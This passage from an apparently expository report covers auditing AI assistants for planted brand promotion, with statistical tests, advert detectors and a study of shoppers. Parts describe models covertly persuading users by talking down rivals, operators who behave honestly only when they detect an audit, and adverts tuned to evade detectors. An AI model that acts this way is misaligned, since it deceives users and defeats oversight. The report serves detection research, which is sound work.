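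If a clean version of the model would also name the service 90% of the time, each mention would have a likelihood ratio of only 100/90, or 1.11, even if the injected model named it every time. In practice the auditor doesn't know the clean rate, so it matters how often clean models have a favourite this strong, and the evidence suggests that such favourites aren't rare. DeepSeek's preference for Google's speech recognition was even stronger. In the *Ask Again* data, every answer put the same item first in 26% of the combinations of question, system and country. Some of those questions had factual answers, so the share for shopping questions may well be lower.

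Suppose a clean model recommends one brand 90% of the time in one out of ten product categories, and that every injection produces a brand this dominant. The likelihood ratio is 10. With prior odds of 1 to 1,000, finding such a brand raises the probability of an injection to only about 1%. Real injections would often produce a less dominant brand, which lowers the ratio further. An auditor who checked thirty categories in a clean model would expect to find about three dominant brands, and could mistake each for evidence of an injection.

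An injection can also be hard to detect when the brand it promotes is already dominant. If planted text raised the service's rate from 90% to 97%, detecting the change would take about 190 answers from the suspect model and as many from a reference model with the same clean rate. Collecting those answers is manageable, but finding such a reference model is much harder because ordinary differences between systems can be far larger than seven percentage points. The praise that Yan and colleagues planted for OpenAI raised the same difficulty.

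The 90% figure is more informative when the auditor combines it with evidence that ordinary popularity would not predict. If the service also appeared in answers about Lisbon and sonnets more often than equally famous companies, its dominance of the invoicing answers would poorly explain those mentions.

### Whether a preference is deserved

A genuine recommendation has to rest on evidence about the products, so a preference may not be genuine even when injection looks unlikely. Most of these audits have no independent measure of that evidence. Monaco and colleagues measured how often people search for a brand, which reflects its fame. An insurer may be popular because it is cheap and pays claims promptly, or because it advertises heavily. Monaco and colleagues leave it to future research to compare recommendations with an independent list of products on the market, matched for price and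 specification.

Chu and Hou wrote the product specifications, so they knew which product was better. When products differed clearly, the models usually chose the better one. When the products were identical, picking CeraVe every time was hard to call a mistake, since many shoppers would also prefer a company they had heard of, but it still put the nine other companies at a disadvantage.

Marketing claims can undermine even this simple standard. When Chu and Hou kept the specifications identical but added claims such as a made-up clinical trial to the unknown brand's description, the unknown brand won 73% of its contests. The added claims gave the model evidence about the product, but that evidence was false. A recommendation based on it is not necessarily genuine, even if it follows reasonably from the description.

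Žatuchin's English answers from Tallinn show that a recommendation can be poor with no sign of a promoter. Two of the six included the user's location in Estonia and a statement that Estonian tax and electronic-invoicing rules favoured local software, but ChatGPT then listed five global products and no Estonian one. A good recommendation can also be planted, because a company with the best invoicing service in the country could still pay someone to plant text about it. An auditor therefore needs different evidence to judge whether a recommendation is good and whether someone planted it.

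To judge the invoicing recommendation on merit, the auditor could simply list, before reading any answers, the services that handle the freelancer's currencies, follow her country's tax rules and fit her budget. If the assistant's favourite isn't on the list, the recommendation is bad, whatever the cause. If it is one of six suitable services but gets 90% of the mentions, merit alone doesn't explain the preference, but fame or injection might.

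None of these studies can guarantee that its baseline is free of injection. The companies behind GPT-5.5, Gemini and Perplexity do not publish all their training data, and answers that use search draw on a web where businesses already plant promotional text. Some brands that seem to be mentioned often because they are popular could owe part of that frequency to planted promotion. Comparing several models wouldn't necessarily reveal this, because the same planted pages could have reached every developer's training data and made all the models mention the brand more often.

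Invented brands avoid this problem, since nobody can have promoted a company that didn't exist. But they only show how a model treats a name it has never seen, not how often a model without injection would recommend a real invoicing service.

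## Statistical tests for a brand that appears too often

To decide whether an assistant names the invoicing service too often, an auditor has to compare its answers with another model's, and plan the comparison before reading any answers. The auditor builds a panel of relevant and unrelated queries, chooses a reference model, collects answers from both models, extracts the brand names, merges variants of the same name, tests for a difference, and confirms any finding on fresh queries.

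A limited literature search in October 2026 found no study that follows all these steps to look for planted promotion. The closest study is probably by Monaco and colleagues, who extracted brand names from repeated answers and corrected for testing many hypotheses at once, but they measured ordinary popularity and asked only about shopping. *The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) describes a protocol for repeated brand audits, also designed for ordinary recommendations. Żatuchin's company sells a product based on the protocol, and the paper's second version withdraws several results because the analysis program had replaced the real answers with synthetic data. The full procedure therefore combines methods from separate studies and from general statistics, and nobody seems to have shown how well the combination works.

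### Building the panel

The panel needs unrelated queries because a clean model rarely names the brand in response to them, and relevant queries because a promotion may appear only in response to those. Real users' questions are a good source of both. Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, collected 2,528 real requests for buying advice, some of which could serve as relevant queries. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, ran a different kind of test with prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. An auditor could draw unrelated queries from WildChat after removing any that touch on clients, payments or accounts. Ideally, the person removing them wouldn't know which brand is under suspicion.

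It is easy to miss brand names in the test queries. *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* (Żatuchin, 2026) corrects an earlier claim that the study's 250 queries contained no brand names. In fact, 55 of them named at least one brand that the study was counting. Queries written by a language model also tend to repeat. When Sielinski had ChatGPT generate 200 questions about multivitamins, only 152 were distinct. Sielinski kept the repeats to imitate real users, but an auditor learns less from a repeated question than from a new one.

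Before asking anything, the auditor should split the panel at random and set one part aside for confirmation.

### Choosing a reference model

The ideal reference is the same system without the suspected promotion. Kriplani came close to this because each altered article differed from its original in exactly one sentence. An auditor who controls the retrieved context can make a similar comparison by removing a page. If the promotion may be in a commercial model's weights, the usual references are an earlier version or another company's model, but these also differ from the suspect model in ways unrelated to promotion. Web search adds further differences. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that ChatGPT and Gemini shared only 5.4% of the websites they displayed for the same query, and in 76.7% of comparisons they shared none.

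Control brands make the auditor less dependent on one reference. These might be ten companies, chosen in advance, that are about as well known as the invoicing service. If the suspect model names more companies of every kind because it writes longer answers, it will name the control brands more often too.

A test can sometimes compare a service only with itself. In *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for providers that secretly lengthen answers to charge more. They sent each question twice, once as written and once with a change meant to elicit a longer answer. Services that were already inflating their answers lengthened them much less. The method had an average detection rate of 85.1% on four open models, with false alarms in under 2% of clean cases, and it flagged 7 of 15 real services. This method would be hard to adapt to stray brand mentions.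 Inflated answers grow less because they are already long, whereas a brand that appears in 2% of answers could still appear in many more.

### Collecting answers and counting names

The auditor should give both models the same prompts over the same period, in random order. Sielinski warns that results can shift during a run when similar questions come in clusters. *Just Ask for a Table* fixed the number of trials for each condition and stored every reply, so others can repeat the count.

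A failed request should not be counted as an answer that omits the brand. Paeng ran extra trials to replace requests that a provider had rejected for exceeding its rate limit. The submitted version of *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* treated 136 empty answers from GPT-5.2 as usable, which would make every brand look slightly rarer in that model's answers. A paired comparison of two models should drop any prompt for which either model returned an empty answer.

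For a brand chosen in advance, a text search is usually enough if it matches whole words and covers the known spellings. A search for the consultancy EY that matches parts of words also finds "they" and "money". Żatuchin reports that an early program with this fault counted EY in 2,912 of 3,750 answers, while the corrected count was 437.

A search over all brands has to find names that the auditor hasn't thought of. Schulte and colleagues used lists of 32 to 51 brands per subject, which would not reveal an unknown product. Monaco and colleagues had a separate model list the brands in each answer, then merged spelling and product-line variants by hand. When they checked 30 answers, 96% of the extracted names were correct. This check would catch wrong names but not names that the model missed.

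### Testing a brand named in advance

If the auditor suspects the invoicing service before seeing any answers, the null hypothesis is that the suspect and reference models name it at the same rate on unrelated queries. The test should be two-sided, because an injection can also make a brand appear less often, as it did for Claude Opus in Paeng's experiment.

Since both models answer the same prompts, the auditor can use the exact McNemar test. It ignores the prompts on which both models name the brand or neither does, because they give no information about which model names it more. If the null hypothesis is true, each remaining prompt is as likely to favour one model as the other, like a coin toss. With n such prompts, of which k favour the model with fewer, the two-sided p-value is

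p = 2 × [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, k)] / 2ⁿ

where C(n, i) is the number of ways of choosing i prompts from n. (If the formula gives more than 1, p is 1.)

In an invented example, each model answers 400 unrelated prompts once. Eighteen prompts draw the brand from the suspect only and 3 from the reference only, so n is 21 and k is 3:

p = 2 × (1 + 21 + 210 + 1,330) / 2,097,152 ≈ 0.0015

If the two models really had the same rate, a split at least this uneven would occur in about one audit in 670.

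### Searching over every brand

That p-value is misleading if the auditor noticed the service only because it stood out in the answers. Suppose the auditor had compared the models on a list of 5,000 brands. The null hypothesis would then be that no brand's rate differs between the models. Even if that were true, as many as seven brands might have a p-value this small by luck.

The Benjamini–Hochberg correction limits the expected share of false findings among the brands that the auditor reports, usually to 5%. The auditor sorts the p-values of all m brands from smallest to largest and finds the last position k at which

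p(k) ≤ 0.05 × k / m

All brands up to that position pass. With 5,000 brands, a brand that stands out alone needs a p-value of at most 0.05/5,000, or 0.00001. The invoicing service fails because its p-value is about 150 times too large. It could pass only if at least 148 other brands had p-values about as small. The correction is less strict when there are fewer comparisons. *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles (2026)* used it for 63 comparisons of advert detectors, where a lone result would need a p-value below about 0.0008.

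Counting all 5,000 brands may be too strict, though. If only ten prompts separate the models on some brand, its p-value can't fall below 0.002, even if all ten favour the suspect. The auditor may leave such brands out of the count, as long as the rule uses only the number of separating prompts and ignores which model they favour. If only 30 brands had 11 or more separating prompts, the smallest p-value would have to be below 0.05/30, about 0.0017, and the invoicing service would meet that threshold. Models may name few brands in soup recipes and sonnets, so this could make a difference. The auditor should settle the rule before looking at the results.

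For drawing up a shortlist, a useful score is the log-odds ratio with a Dirichlet prior. The prior adds an imaginary count, a, to each brand's real count in both models, larger for brands that are common in some background collection of text. This keeps a brand from topping the list merely because one model named it twice and the other never did. If the suspect names the brand s times among S brand mentions, the reference names it r times among R, and the imaginary counts for all brands sum to A, the score is

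δ = ln[(s + a) / (S + A − s − a)] − ln[(r + a) / (R + A − r − a)]

z = δ / √[1/(s + a) + 1/(r + a)]

Suppose that each model makes 300 brand mentions and A is 500. An obscure brand with an imaginary count of 1 gets a z of 2.9 if the suspect names it 18 times and the reference names it 3 times. If the suspect names it twice and the reference never does, z is only 1.0, although the odds ratio would be infinite without the prior. A famous brand with an imaginary count of 20 gets a z of 2.0 from the same 18 and 3 mentions.

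The ranking alone is not enough to establish promotional injection, because the formula assumes that mentions are independent and doesn't correct for the number of brands searched. Counting each brand at most once per answer reduces the dependence between mentions.

### Confirming the result on fresh queries

The invoicing service failed the corrected test but is still a good candidate, so the auditor can now name it in advance and test it on the queries set aside at the start. In the example, only the suspect model mentions the brand on 16 of these fresh prompts, and only the reference model mentions it on 2. Because this tests a single brand, the ordinary threshold of 0.05 applies, and the service passes.

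| Test | Suspect only | Reference only | p-value | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service named in advance | 18 | 3 | 0.0015 | 0.05 | Passes |
| Service found among 5,000 brands | 18 | 3 | 0.0015 | 0.00001 | Fails |
| Service tested on fresh queries | 16 | 2 | 0.0013 | 0.05 | Passes |

The fresh result is more convincing than the original one, though hardly more lopsided, because the auditor had only one chance to get it. If the first panel had produced five candidates, a single success among them would need a p-value below 0.01.

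A retest on fresh queries has to use new questions, not repeat the old ones. For *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?*, Żatuchin put the same 250 queries to the same three systems in February and September 2026, having fixed part of the analysis plan in between. The ranking of brands by average mention rate barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.994. This is good evidence that brand preferences can be stable over seven months, but any effect of one query's odd wording would also have recurred, because the wording was the same both times.

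The probability that the suspect model is clean depends on the prior odds of injection as well as the data, so a p-value of 0.0013 doesn't mean that this probability is 0.13%. Even if injection were the only possible cause of a difference, a split of 16 to 2 would multiply the odds of injection by at most about 490. Prior odds of 1 to 1,000 would then rise to at most about 1 to 2, or a probability of about one in three.

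With enough prompts, a test that compares the mention rates of two models will detect ordinary differences between clean models, so a significant result can have causes other than injection. Comparing the suspect with several reference models is fairer. If the suspect is just another clean model, it has a 1 in 20 chance of having the highest mention rate among 20 models. Ranking first is therefore evidence only at the 5% level, however many questions each model is asked.

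### How many prompts the auditor needs

If a promotion has an activation rate of q, the chance that at least one of n independent prompts triggers it is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If a model mentions a brand in 1% of its responses, 298 prompts give a 95% chance of at least one mention. One mention is not enough for a significant result on the McNemar test. Even if the reference model never names the brand, five prompts on which the suspect model does give a p-value of 0.063, so the suspect model has to name it on at least six to reach significance at the 0.05 level.

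| Activation rate | Prompts for a 95% chance of one mention | Prompts for a 95% chance of six mentions |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 58 | about 210 |
| 1% | 298 | about 1,050 |
| 0.1% | 2,994 | about 10,500 |

Asking each question several times is a poor substitute for asking more questions, because answers to the same prompt tend to agree. If the correlation between them is ρ and the auditor collects m answers to each prompt, then N answers in total are worth about

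N / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With five runs on each of 400 prompts and a correlation of 0.5, the 2,000 answers are worth 2,000/3, or about 667. Even an unlimited number of runs on those 400 prompts could never be worth more than 800.

The true correlation depends on what the auditor counts. Żatuchin's analysis of the 250 queries in *The Dice Roll Method* implies a correlation of about 0.84 for the number of brands in an answer, on a logarithmic scale. At that level, the 2,000 answers would be worth only about 460. Stray mentions may be much less consistent, especially if they come from a weak tendency in the model's weights, and a small pilot would show whether they are. Żatuchin recommends using the pilot to calculate the number of runs per prompt, as four times the variance within prompts divided by the variance between them, so that 80% of the variation in the averages reflects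 real differences between prompts. This formula gives less than one run for the 250 queries. For five versions of a single gift question, the data were too noisy to give a usable number.

Ignoring the correlation between answers to the same prompt can produce a false positive. Suppose the suspect model mentions the invoicing service 18 times, all in answers to four prompts that the auditor asked five times each, and the reference model never mentions it. Treating the mentions as independent gives a p-value of 0.000008. But only the four prompts are independent, and the same model would have more mentions on all four by chance one time in eight, so the p-value should be 0.125.

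The remedy is to resample whole prompts. Monaco and colleagues did this with the bootstrap, keeping all the answers to each prompt they drew. An auditor comparing two models would first calculate, for each prompt, the share of the suspect model's answers that name the brand minus the reference model's share, then resample those differences. In the example with 18 and 3 prompts, the average difference is 3.75 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.5 to 6. To get a p-value, the auditor can randomly swap the two models' labels for each whole prompt, repeat this thousands of times, and calculate how often the average difference is at least as large as the observed one. When each model answers once, this reproduces the McNemar result. The bootstrap interval is useless if neither model ever names the brand, because no resample will contain a mention and the interval will have zero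 width.

### Comparing relevant and unrelated queries

A model may name the invoicing service more often than the reference simply because it has a stronger ordinary preference for it. That preference should be most visible when somebody asks about invoicing. The auditor can therefore compare the size of the excess on the two kinds of query, using odds (the share of answers with the brand divided by the share without it):

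contrast = odds ratio on unrelated queries / odds ratio on relevant queries

where each odds ratio is the suspect's odds divided by the reference's. Suppose that the two models never name the service on the same unrelated prompt, so their rates there are 4.5% and 0.75%, an odds ratio of 6.2. On 400 relevant questions, the suspect names it 60% of the time and the reference 55%, an odds ratio of 1.2. The contrast is about 5.1, with an approximate 95% interval from 1.4 to 18.

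A slightly stronger preference for the brand would not easily explain a contrast this far above 1. A contrast near 1 would suggest a preference of similar strength everywhere. A contrast below 1 means the excess is mostly in the relevant answers, which either a confined injection or ordinary baseline brand bias would produce. These interpretations assume that a clean model's preferences carry over to unrelated questions in a fairly regular way, which nobody appears to have measured. Calculating the same contrast for the control brands would be a partial check. If several of them also had a contrast of about 5, the invoicing service's contrast would be little evidence of injection.

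### Testing whole answers instead of brand names

Some tests compare complete answers and need no list of brands. Zhu and colleagues designed the rank-based uniformity test to check whether a company that offers an open model is running that model rather than a cheaper or altered version. The null hypothesis is that, for every prompt, answers from the company's service have the same distribution as answers from an authentic copy on the auditor's computer.

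For each of 100 prompts, the auditor collects one answer from the service and 100 from the authentic copy. Each answer gets a score based on how surprising its tokens are to the authentic copy. At every token, the copy ranks all possible next tokens by probability, and the score is the average logarithm of the rank of the token actually used. The service's answer to a prompt then gets a position between 0 and 1:

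r = (reference answers with a lower score + U × reference answers with the same score) / m

Here m is the number of reference answers, and U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. An r of 0.97 means that the service's answer scores higher than about 97 of the copy's own 100. If the two models are the same, the values of r should spread evenly between 0 and 1. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how far n sorted values depart from that:

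ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r(i)]²

The sum runs over all n positions. The auditor concludes that the models differ if a value of ω² this large would occur less than 5% of the time under the null hypothesis.

Zhu and colleagues varied the share of queries that went to an altered model from none to all, then averaged the test's detection rate over that range. The average was 0.86 to 0.90 when the alteration was a hidden system prompt meant to defeat the model's safety training. A sponsor's hidden instructions might be detectable the same way, though Zhu and colleagues did not test any. For lightly compressed copies of Gemma and Mistral, the average was about 0.05, no better than the false-alarm rate.

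A positive result shows that two models differ, but is not enough to establish that one of them promotes anything. Zhu and colleagues found a difference in more than 96% of trials when they tested Llama 3.2 as served by two commercial providers, but they could not determine the cause from that result. The test could also miss real promotion. The researchers cut answers off at 30 tokens, which would exclude an invoicing advert at the end of a soup recipe. A promotion with a 2% activation rate would affect about two of the 100 ranks, too few to change ω² noticeably. The method also requires a trustworthy local copy of the model, which rules out closed models such as GPT-5.5.

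Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, compare a service with the developer's official one, so they don't need a local copy. They ask five simple multiple-choice questions, such as picking a number or a colour, 50 times each. They compare the two services' answers to each question with a chi-squared test, then combine the five p-values into one. Across the four models they studied in most detail, more than 99.5% of the decisions were correct. But the test is also sensitive to harmless changes in settings. When DeepSeek's model received an added instruction about the style or format of its answers, the test reported a difference at least 99% of the time. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that the test can't distinguish a substituted model from added web search or other tools. It is even less suited to finding promotion, because an answer that only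 names a colour can't include an advert.

### Where the brand tests can fail

A reference model may have learned from the same planted web pages as the suspect. If both name the service in 4.5% of answers to unrelated queries, the prompts where only one model names it will split about evenly between the two, and the McNemar test will show no significant difference. The control brands would still help, because the suspect would name the invoicing service far more often than similar companies. An older reference model, trained before the suspected campaign began, could also help. But that model may predate the service, in which case every legitimate mention by the suspect would look excessive. Using both an old reference and a current one is safer, with caution if they disagree.

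The provider may also update the suspect model during the audit, sometimes without changing its name. Żatuchin's protocol records the model's identifier and the date for every request and compares results from the first and second halves of the collection. The test by Miao and colleagues could serve as a further check, because its sensitivity to small changes is an advantage here. An auditor could collect 5,000 multiple-choice answers from the suspect model before the audit and compare 250 new ones with them at the end. For the four models whose costs the researchers estimated, the initial collection would cost less than a dollar and the later comparison less than five cents. If the model has changed, the auditor should analyse the two periods separately.

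Even rare extraction errors can matter, because genuine stray mentions are also rare. A program that wrongly finds the service in 1% of answers will produce about four false mentions per model in 400 prompts, more than the reference model's three real ones in the example. These errors tend to hide a real difference if they are equally common in both models, and can create a false one if one model's style causes more of them. Only 21 prompts determined the p-value, so a person can read all the answers to them, preferably without knowing which model wrote each one. Reading a random sample of the answers without a match would help find mentions the program missed.

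Someone planting a promotion can also make it too rare to detect. Cutting the activation rate from 1% to 0.1% raises the number of prompts needed for six mentions from about 1,050 to about 10,500. The promoter loses nine tenths of the mentions in unrelated answers, but those probably produce few sales.

It is even easier for the promoter to limit the brand mentions to relevant queries. The unrelated half of the panel then shows no excess, as it would with a trigger. The relevant half may show one, but ordinary differences between models can easily be as large.

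An operator who recognises the audit could also answer the auditor honestly and promote the service to everyone else. Zhu and colleagues used ordinary users' prompts partly to make the audit harder to recognise, but they did not test their method against a provider who knew exactly how it worked. If 400 unrelated prompts produce no mentions, the auditor can be about 95% confident that the activation rate on such prompts is below 0.75%, provided the service treated the auditor like any other user.

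## Detecting promotion in a single answer

The brand tests need hundreds of answers and a reference model, but a user who suspects an advert usually has only one answer. Several research groups have therefore trained classifiers to detect adverts in an answer from its wording alone. A good classifier would also help detect promotion that appears only in answers to relevant questions, which a query panel detects poorly.

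### Adverts inserted into real search answers

Schmidt, Zelch and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Generated Native Ads in Conversational Search*, collected 4,868 search phrases that advertisers compete for, on ten subjects such as banking, cars and holidays. They entered each phrase twice into YouChat and twice into Microsoft Copilot, which both search the web before answering. They then used GPT-4 to add mention of a suitable product and some of its good qualities to many of the answers. The resulting Webis Generated Native Ads 2024 dataset has 11,303 original answers and 6,041 containing adverts. In an example from Touché's *Advertisement in Retrieval-Augmented Generation 2025*, the web page of a competition that used the dataset, the query is about opening an online account with Union Bank, and the altered answer adds that the bank's home loans have some of the best rates in the market.

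The researchers used two small models as detectors, MiniLM and MPNet, which turn a sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They fine-tuned both on pairs of neighbouring sentences, some with an advert in one of the two. They trained on nine subjects and tested on the tenth to see whether the detectors could handle a new subject. MPNet's recall, the share of adverts it found, was between 93% and 100%. Its precision, the share of its alarms that were correct, was between 84% and 98%. GPT-4 had no training examples and did much worse on a test set covering all ten subjects, with a recall of 77% and a precision of 48%. That version of GPT-4 is now far out of date, so the result is weak evidence about current models.

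Many of the false alarms came from ordinary answers that already sounded like advertising. When a query names a brand, the search may find the brand's own website, and the answer can copy the website's tone. One unaltered answer about JetBlue Vacations praised the company's "seamless planning process", and MPNet flagged it. Three people reviewed 50 of GPT-4's false alarms, mixed with 50 adverts that it had missed. For 26 of the 50 false alarms, at least two of the reviewers agreed with GPT-4 that the answer contained advertising.

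Schmidt and colleagues consider such alarms correct for an ad blocker, whose user presumably wants the sales talk removed wherever it came from. But an auditor looking for promotional injection should count them as errors. A company that praises its product on its own website hasn't necessarily planted anything, and someone who asks about JetBlue can expect an answer based on JetBlue's pages.

Precision also depends on how common adverts are. About a third of the answers in the dataset had one. Judging by its scores on the test set covering all ten subjects, MPNet flagged roughly 1% of the answers without adverts. At that rate, if only one answer in 1,000 contained an advert, about nine in ten of its flags would be false.

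### The Touché competition

Touché is a yearly series of competitions in which research teams work on the same task. In 2025, teams developed detectors with the 2024 dataset, and the organisers tested them on 6,748 new answers, of which 2,055 contained adverts. The new answers came from four search assistants, the products came from real sponsored search results, and six different models wrote the adverts. The organisers ranked detectors by F1, which combines precision and recall and is high only when both are:

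F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table gives some of the results from Kiesel, Çöltekin and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of Touché 2025*.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa from team JU-NLP (first place) | 78.8% | 75.8% | 0.773 |
| DeBERTa from team Git Gud (second place) | 98.3% | 47.3% | 0.639 |
| MiniLM, entered by the organisers for comparison | 72.8% | 48.2% | 0.580 |
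| MPNet from team JU-NLP, first version | 30.5% | 100% | 0.467 |
| Llama 3.1, given a few examples | 50.0% | 0.0% | 0.001 |

The MPNet entry had a precision of 30.5%, the same as the share of answers that had adverts, and an F1 of 0.467, so it must have flagged practically every answer. A team could get that F1 without a detector by flagging everything. Llama flagged only two of the 6,748 answers.

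MiniLM had found 91% of the adverts in the 2024 test set that covered all ten subjects, so its recall fell by nearly half when the adverts changed. The winning team's paper, *IU-NLP at Touché* (Dutta, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025), has a similar gap between the F1 scores in its abstract, 0.99 to 1.00, and those in its results table, 0.773 and 0.511. The table matches the official scores. The higher figures probably come from the 2024 data, on which the team had trained its detectors.

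In the other half of the competition, teams generated answers containing adverts meant to escape detection. JU-NLP trained a model to prefer wordings that another model was less likely to detect. The organisers' detector, though trained on the newer data, missed 27.9% of the team's adverts. TeamCMU used its own detector to choose the least detectable versions of its adverts. That detector found only 22.5% of them, compared with 66.0% of other teams' adverts. An operator with a copy of an auditor's detector could presumably use it in the same way.

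Detectors missed some adverts because the adverts fitted the question too well. The organisers' detector missed adverts for a "PlayStation 4 console" in answers about playing online games on a PS4. Nearly all the adverts that MiniLM and MPNet missed in the tests by Schmidt and colleagues were of this kind, such as one for PNC Virtual Wallet in answer to "pnc online". Unrelated queries have the same weakness, so a detector may not make up for it. For example, an advert for invoicing software in an answer about invoicing is hard to find with either method.

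### Adverts in unfamiliar styles

*Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles* tested what happens when advertisers change how they write. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering with the help of retrieved documents.) The paper defines four styles by combining two choices. An advert is either overt, drawing attention to the product, or covert, mentioning it unobtrusively, perhaps as one option among several. It is also either emotional, appealing to feelings, or rational, giving reasons such as a low price or a long battery life.

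The researchers trained seven detectors on a larger Webis dataset from 2025, whose adverts came from older models such as GPT-4o. Its test portion had 1,904 answers with adverts and 4,316 without. They then had both the older models and newer ones, including GPT-5-mini, rewrite the 1,904 adverts in each style, for the same products and in the same answers. They also had the newer models follow the dataset's original instructions, which brought the total to nine new test sets. The instructions for covert rational adverts banned several stock openings, including "for those". GPT-4 had introduced 399 of its adverts in the 2024 dataset with "for those who", and the detectors had learned to recognise the phrase.

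The table shows the share of adverts that four of the detectors found. The random forest's only input is which words a sentence contains. The versions of BERT and ModernBERT shown take the whole answer as input and label each token as part of an advert or not.

| Adverts | Random forest | MiniLM | BERT | ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test set | 91.4% | 93.8% | 98.3% | 99.8% |
| New models, original instructions | 72.1% | 87.1% | 97.9% | 99.8% |
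| New models, overt emotional | 71.1% | 93.2% | 99.1% | 99.9% |
| New models, overt rational | 67.4% | 80.5% | 97.3% | 99.7% |
| New models, covert emotional | 43.1% | 71.2% | 92.6% | 98.8% |
| New models, covert rational | 43.0% | 62.7% | 90.5% | 98.9% |

MiniLM found 1,785 of the 1,904 original adverts and missed 119. When the newer models wrote covert emotional adverts for the same products, it found 1,355 and missed 549. The researchers compared the odds of detection, the number of adverts found for each one missed:

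odds ratio = (1,355 / 549) / (1,785 / 119) = 2.47 / 15.0 = 0.165

An odds ratio of 1 would mean that the change made no difference. Before the change, MiniLM found 15 adverts for each one it missed; afterwards, it found about two and a half. The 95% interval for the odds ratio is 0.13 to 0.20, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Changing only the style, while keeping the older models, reduced the detection rate to 79.9%, and changing only the models reduced it to 87.1%. MiniLM had evidently learned some habits of particular writers as well as whatever adverts have in common.

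The interval covers only the chance variation in this one comparison, so it doesn't predict the effect of another unfamiliar style. For covert rational adverts from the newer models, the odds ratio is lower, at about 0.11. A detector can still be useful when the odds ratio is low. ModernBERT missed 3 of the original adverts and 22 of the covert emotional ones, an odds ratio of about 0.13, but still found 98.8% of the covert emotional adverts.

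An alarm from MiniLM remains good evidence of an advert even when the advert's style is unfamiliar. MiniLM's precision implies that it flagged about 44 of the 4,316 answers without adverts, or 1.0%, so the likelihood ratio of an alarm is about 92 for the original adverts and 70 for the covert emotional ones. The absence of an alarm loses much more of its value as evidence, dividing the odds of an advert by about 16 for the original adverts but by only 3.4 for the covert emotional ones. These figures assume that the false-alarm rate stays the same, which the study couldn't check because the answers without adverts were identical in all the test sets.

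ModernBERT's results are strong, but the researchers inserted every advert into a finished answer, using a writing model that was given a list of qualities to promote. Promotion that comes from a model's weights or a retrieved page may read differently. For example, Kriplani's altered web articles named a brand once without praising it, and none of these studies ran a detector on answers based on such pages. ModernBERT was also less reliable at marking which words belonged to the product, the advertiser and the rest of the advert, and an ad blocker would need that information. Touché's *Advertisement in Retrieval-Augmented Generation 2026* added tasks on locating and removing adverts.

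### What shoppers notice

People can be good at spotting adverts when asked to look for them. The three people who reviewed GPT-4's errors found 47 of the 50 adverts it had missed. But people who were busy shopping noticed far less in a study by Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*.

In the experiment, 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States each chose a book to receive from a catalogue of about 5,500. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the displayed books as "sponsored", so someone unaffected by the promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others talked to one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Results were similar for all five models. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether the system had seemed biased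 and, if so, which books it had favoured. Detection accuracy is the share of the books a participant named that were sponsored, and it is zero for anyone who noticed no bias.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat with sponsored books first, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
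| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

In the ordinary persuasion condition, 22.3% of participants noticed any bias, and about 80% of the books they named were sponsored. When the model was instructed to hide its aim, only 14.6% noticed. Judging by the reported figures, about 12% of search page users reported bias, but the books they named were sponsored only slightly more often than chance. Hidden persuasion therefore made people only slightly more suspicious than the search page did, while nearly doubling the share who chose a sponsored book.

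The labels reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 percentage points, which could be chance. Accuracy was surprisingly low, at 35.1%, when the sponsored books carried a label. Salvi and colleagues suggest that participants may not have connected a book's label with bias in the chatbot. If so, the 35.1% understates how many people noticed which books were sponsored.

The models promoted books partly by talking down the alternatives. In the ordinary persuasion condition, they attached caveats or warnings to other books 55 percentage points more often than to sponsored ones, and they wrote 67 more words about each sponsored book. Caveats about the alternatives were also the tactic most strongly associated with a participant choosing a sponsored book. This association may not be causal, because the models chose their tactics to suit each conversation.

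Counting mentions would miss this kind of steering because the chatbot also named the other books. The recommendation rate would be more informative. A detector trained on inserted praise might catch the superlatives about a sponsored book, but it wasn't trained to flag a lukewarm sentence about a rival.

Each participant had one low-stakes shopping session, so the results may not carry over to larger purchases. A single session also gave them no chance to notice a brand recurring in unrelated conversations, as the freelancer did when answers about both soup and Lisbon mentioned her invoicing service.

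### The same brand in natural sentences

Suppose an auditor names the invoicing service as the target brand, then asks an assistant a hundred unrelated questions. Three answers mention it, each in a mild and helpful sentence. Two other answers each contain one conspicuous sentence about a different company. The table shows how a wording detector and a count of mentions would probably treat these five invented answers.

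| Question | What the answer says | Detector | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lentil soup recipe | You can note the cost of a batch in the invoicing service | Misses it | Catches the repetition |
| Weekend in Lisbon | The invoicing service can store your tram receipts | Misses it | Catches the repetition |
| Repotting a fern | The invoicing service can remind you to water it | Misses it | Catches the repetition |
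| Cleaning a tent | A spray gives "unbeatable protection", copied from its maker's website | False alarm | Correctly ignores it |
| Removing a wine stain | A carpet cleaner will make your home "shine again", planted by its maker | Catches it | Misses it |

The detector misses the invoicing service because it scores each answer separately, and no single sentence is suspicious enough. It also cannot distinguish the tent spray from the carpet cleaner, because both sentences read like adverts. The count misses the carpet cleaner because almost any company might appear once in a hundred answers. The count can also raise a false alarm if the mentions come from a note that the user asked the assistant to keep.

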